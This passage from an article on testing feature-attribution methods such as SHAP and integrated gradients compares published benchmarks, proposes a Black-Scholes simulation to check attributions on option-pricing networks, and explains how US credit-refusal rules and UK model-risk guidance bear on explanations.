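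But the answer key in this benchmark describes the data rather than the classifier. It counts a pixel as important only if it belongs to a shape, even if the classifier uses other pixels to cancel out noise. A finance model can use inputs the same way. Suppose a fund's return is the manager's skill plus the market's return, and the two are independent. The market's return alone can't be used to predict skill, but the best model for estimating skill subtracts it from the fund's return. Clark and colleagues would count an attribution to the market as a false positive, although the model needs that input to estimate skill correctly.

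In 2025, Lee and colleagues instead built a separate small network for each behaviour that might cause problems for attribution methods. In one, a yes-or-no input cancels the effect of another input. In another, an input matters precisely when it is zero, as a count of missed payments might. A third changes an input's weight according to a category, so that salary counts differently for older and younger clients. A Black-Scholes test includes none of these behaviours. Separate results are more useful than a single overall score because a lender can check those for the behaviours its own model is likely to have.

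The most recent comparison covers several types of data. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, trained one model on bird silhouettes, another on the outlines of those silhouettes turned into time series, and a third on a table with three inputs. They based the right answer on how much the model's output changed when they altered part of the input. These are the average scores for similarity to that answer, where 1 is perfect:

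| Method | Images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found that the best method changes with the type of data, which they take as evidence that no method is best everywhere. However, they also changed how they determined the correct attributions. For the images and time series, they removed a whole body part, such as a wing. For the table, they lowered one input by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient, so the raw gradient's score of 0.980 was nearly guaranteed.

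The table's formula shows how much this matters. The score before the yes-or-no cut-off is

0.5·sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25·sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125·sin(πx₃/2)

At inputs of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, slightly reducing each input in turn changes the score in the proportions 23%, 51% and 26%. The exact contributions measured from a baseline of zero are 65%, 23% and 12%. Exact integrated gradients would therefore have a similarity of only 0.58 to an answer key based on small reductions, even with no error in the method. Scoring SHAP against the Greeks creates the same mismatch.

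*AGOP-IxG* (2026) handles this better in its linear test, which has five real inputs and 15 decoys. It defines the right answer as each weight times the input's difference from its average, and uses that average as the baseline for the methods. But it takes absolute values, so the test cannot detect a wrong sign.

SHAP therefore has almost no error in one benchmark and a mediocre score in another, and much of the difference comes from what each benchmark measured. A lender using published results should first find a benchmark whose definition and baseline match its own, then compare the scores.

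### Networks that run a known algorithm

Researchers who study language models use a similar strategy. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Researchers then know what the network computes and which parts carry out each step, so they can check whether an interpretability method finds those parts. Compiling the weights also avoids the training error that complicates a Black-Scholes test. But compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, so a method could succeed on them and still fail on a real language model.

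### A network trained on S&P 500 options

*Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* applied SHAP to networks trained on market prices, and maturity and strike ranked highly. As in other studies without a known formula, nobody can say whether that ranking is right for those networks, or whether different networks would have learned the same thing.

A matched simulation could narrow this down:

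1. Keep every row of the real data, including the index level, strike, maturity, interest rate and volatility, so that the inputs remain correlated as they were in the market.
2. Replace the prices that the network has to learn with Black-Scholes prices for the same dates and contracts.
3. Train the same network design on the same split of the data, with several seeds.
4. Run SHAP on the new networks with the original settings and background rows.
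5. Compute the exact SHAP values on the formula for the same background rows.
6. Repeat with Heston prices, and with noise about as large as the gap between bid and ask prices.

If the SHAP values for the simulated networks are far from the exact values, there is little reason to trust the original ranking, because the procedure fails even when the formula is simple. If they are close, the tester can compare the simulated ranking with the ranking from market prices. Maturity and strike might rank high in both because they vary so widely across the contracts in the data. The original ranking would then reflect the selection of options more than how the market prices them.

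A ranking that appears only with market prices would be more interesting, but it would not prove that the market works differently from Black-Scholes. The network could also have fitted noise or been affected by a missing input, and the versions with noise and with Heston prices help check for these.

The simulation could also clarify why the other inputs' SHAP values fell in some periods when the study added the Black-Scholes price as an input. In the simulated data, that price is also the target, so a network can output it without using the other inputs. Those inputs should then get attributions near zero, even though they determine the price.

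### What bank supervisors ask of explanations

US rules on refusing credit come close to specifying an attribution. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issues and bank supervisors enforce, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. The Bureau's official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. An explanation that is true to the data but not to the model would fail this requirement.

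The commentary leaves the choice of method to the lender but gives two acceptable ones for credit scorecards. The lender can look for the factors where the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. For a scorecard that adds up points, the shortfalls are the Shapley values against each group, with the sign reversed. The two groups can give different reasons:

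| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 20 | 35 | 24 |
| Income | 25 | 30 | 33 |
| Employment | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The main reason for the refusal is credit history if the applicant is compared with all applicants (a shortfall of 15 points), but income if the comparison is with those who just passed (a shortfall of 8 points). Both answers are acceptable under the commentary, so a lender should record its baseline along with its reasons.

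In its 2023 supervisory statement, *Model risk management principles for banks*, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority lists interpretability and explainability among the factors a bank may consider when rating a model's complexity. It also expects independent validation of models, but it does not require SHAP or any other attribution method.

A formula test can be part of that validation, as evidence that the bank's software computes the attribution the bank says it does. To support the reasons it gives a particular applicant, the bank also has to test the model that made the decision. For example, it can replace the applicant's income with the baseline value, run the model again and see how much the score changes.
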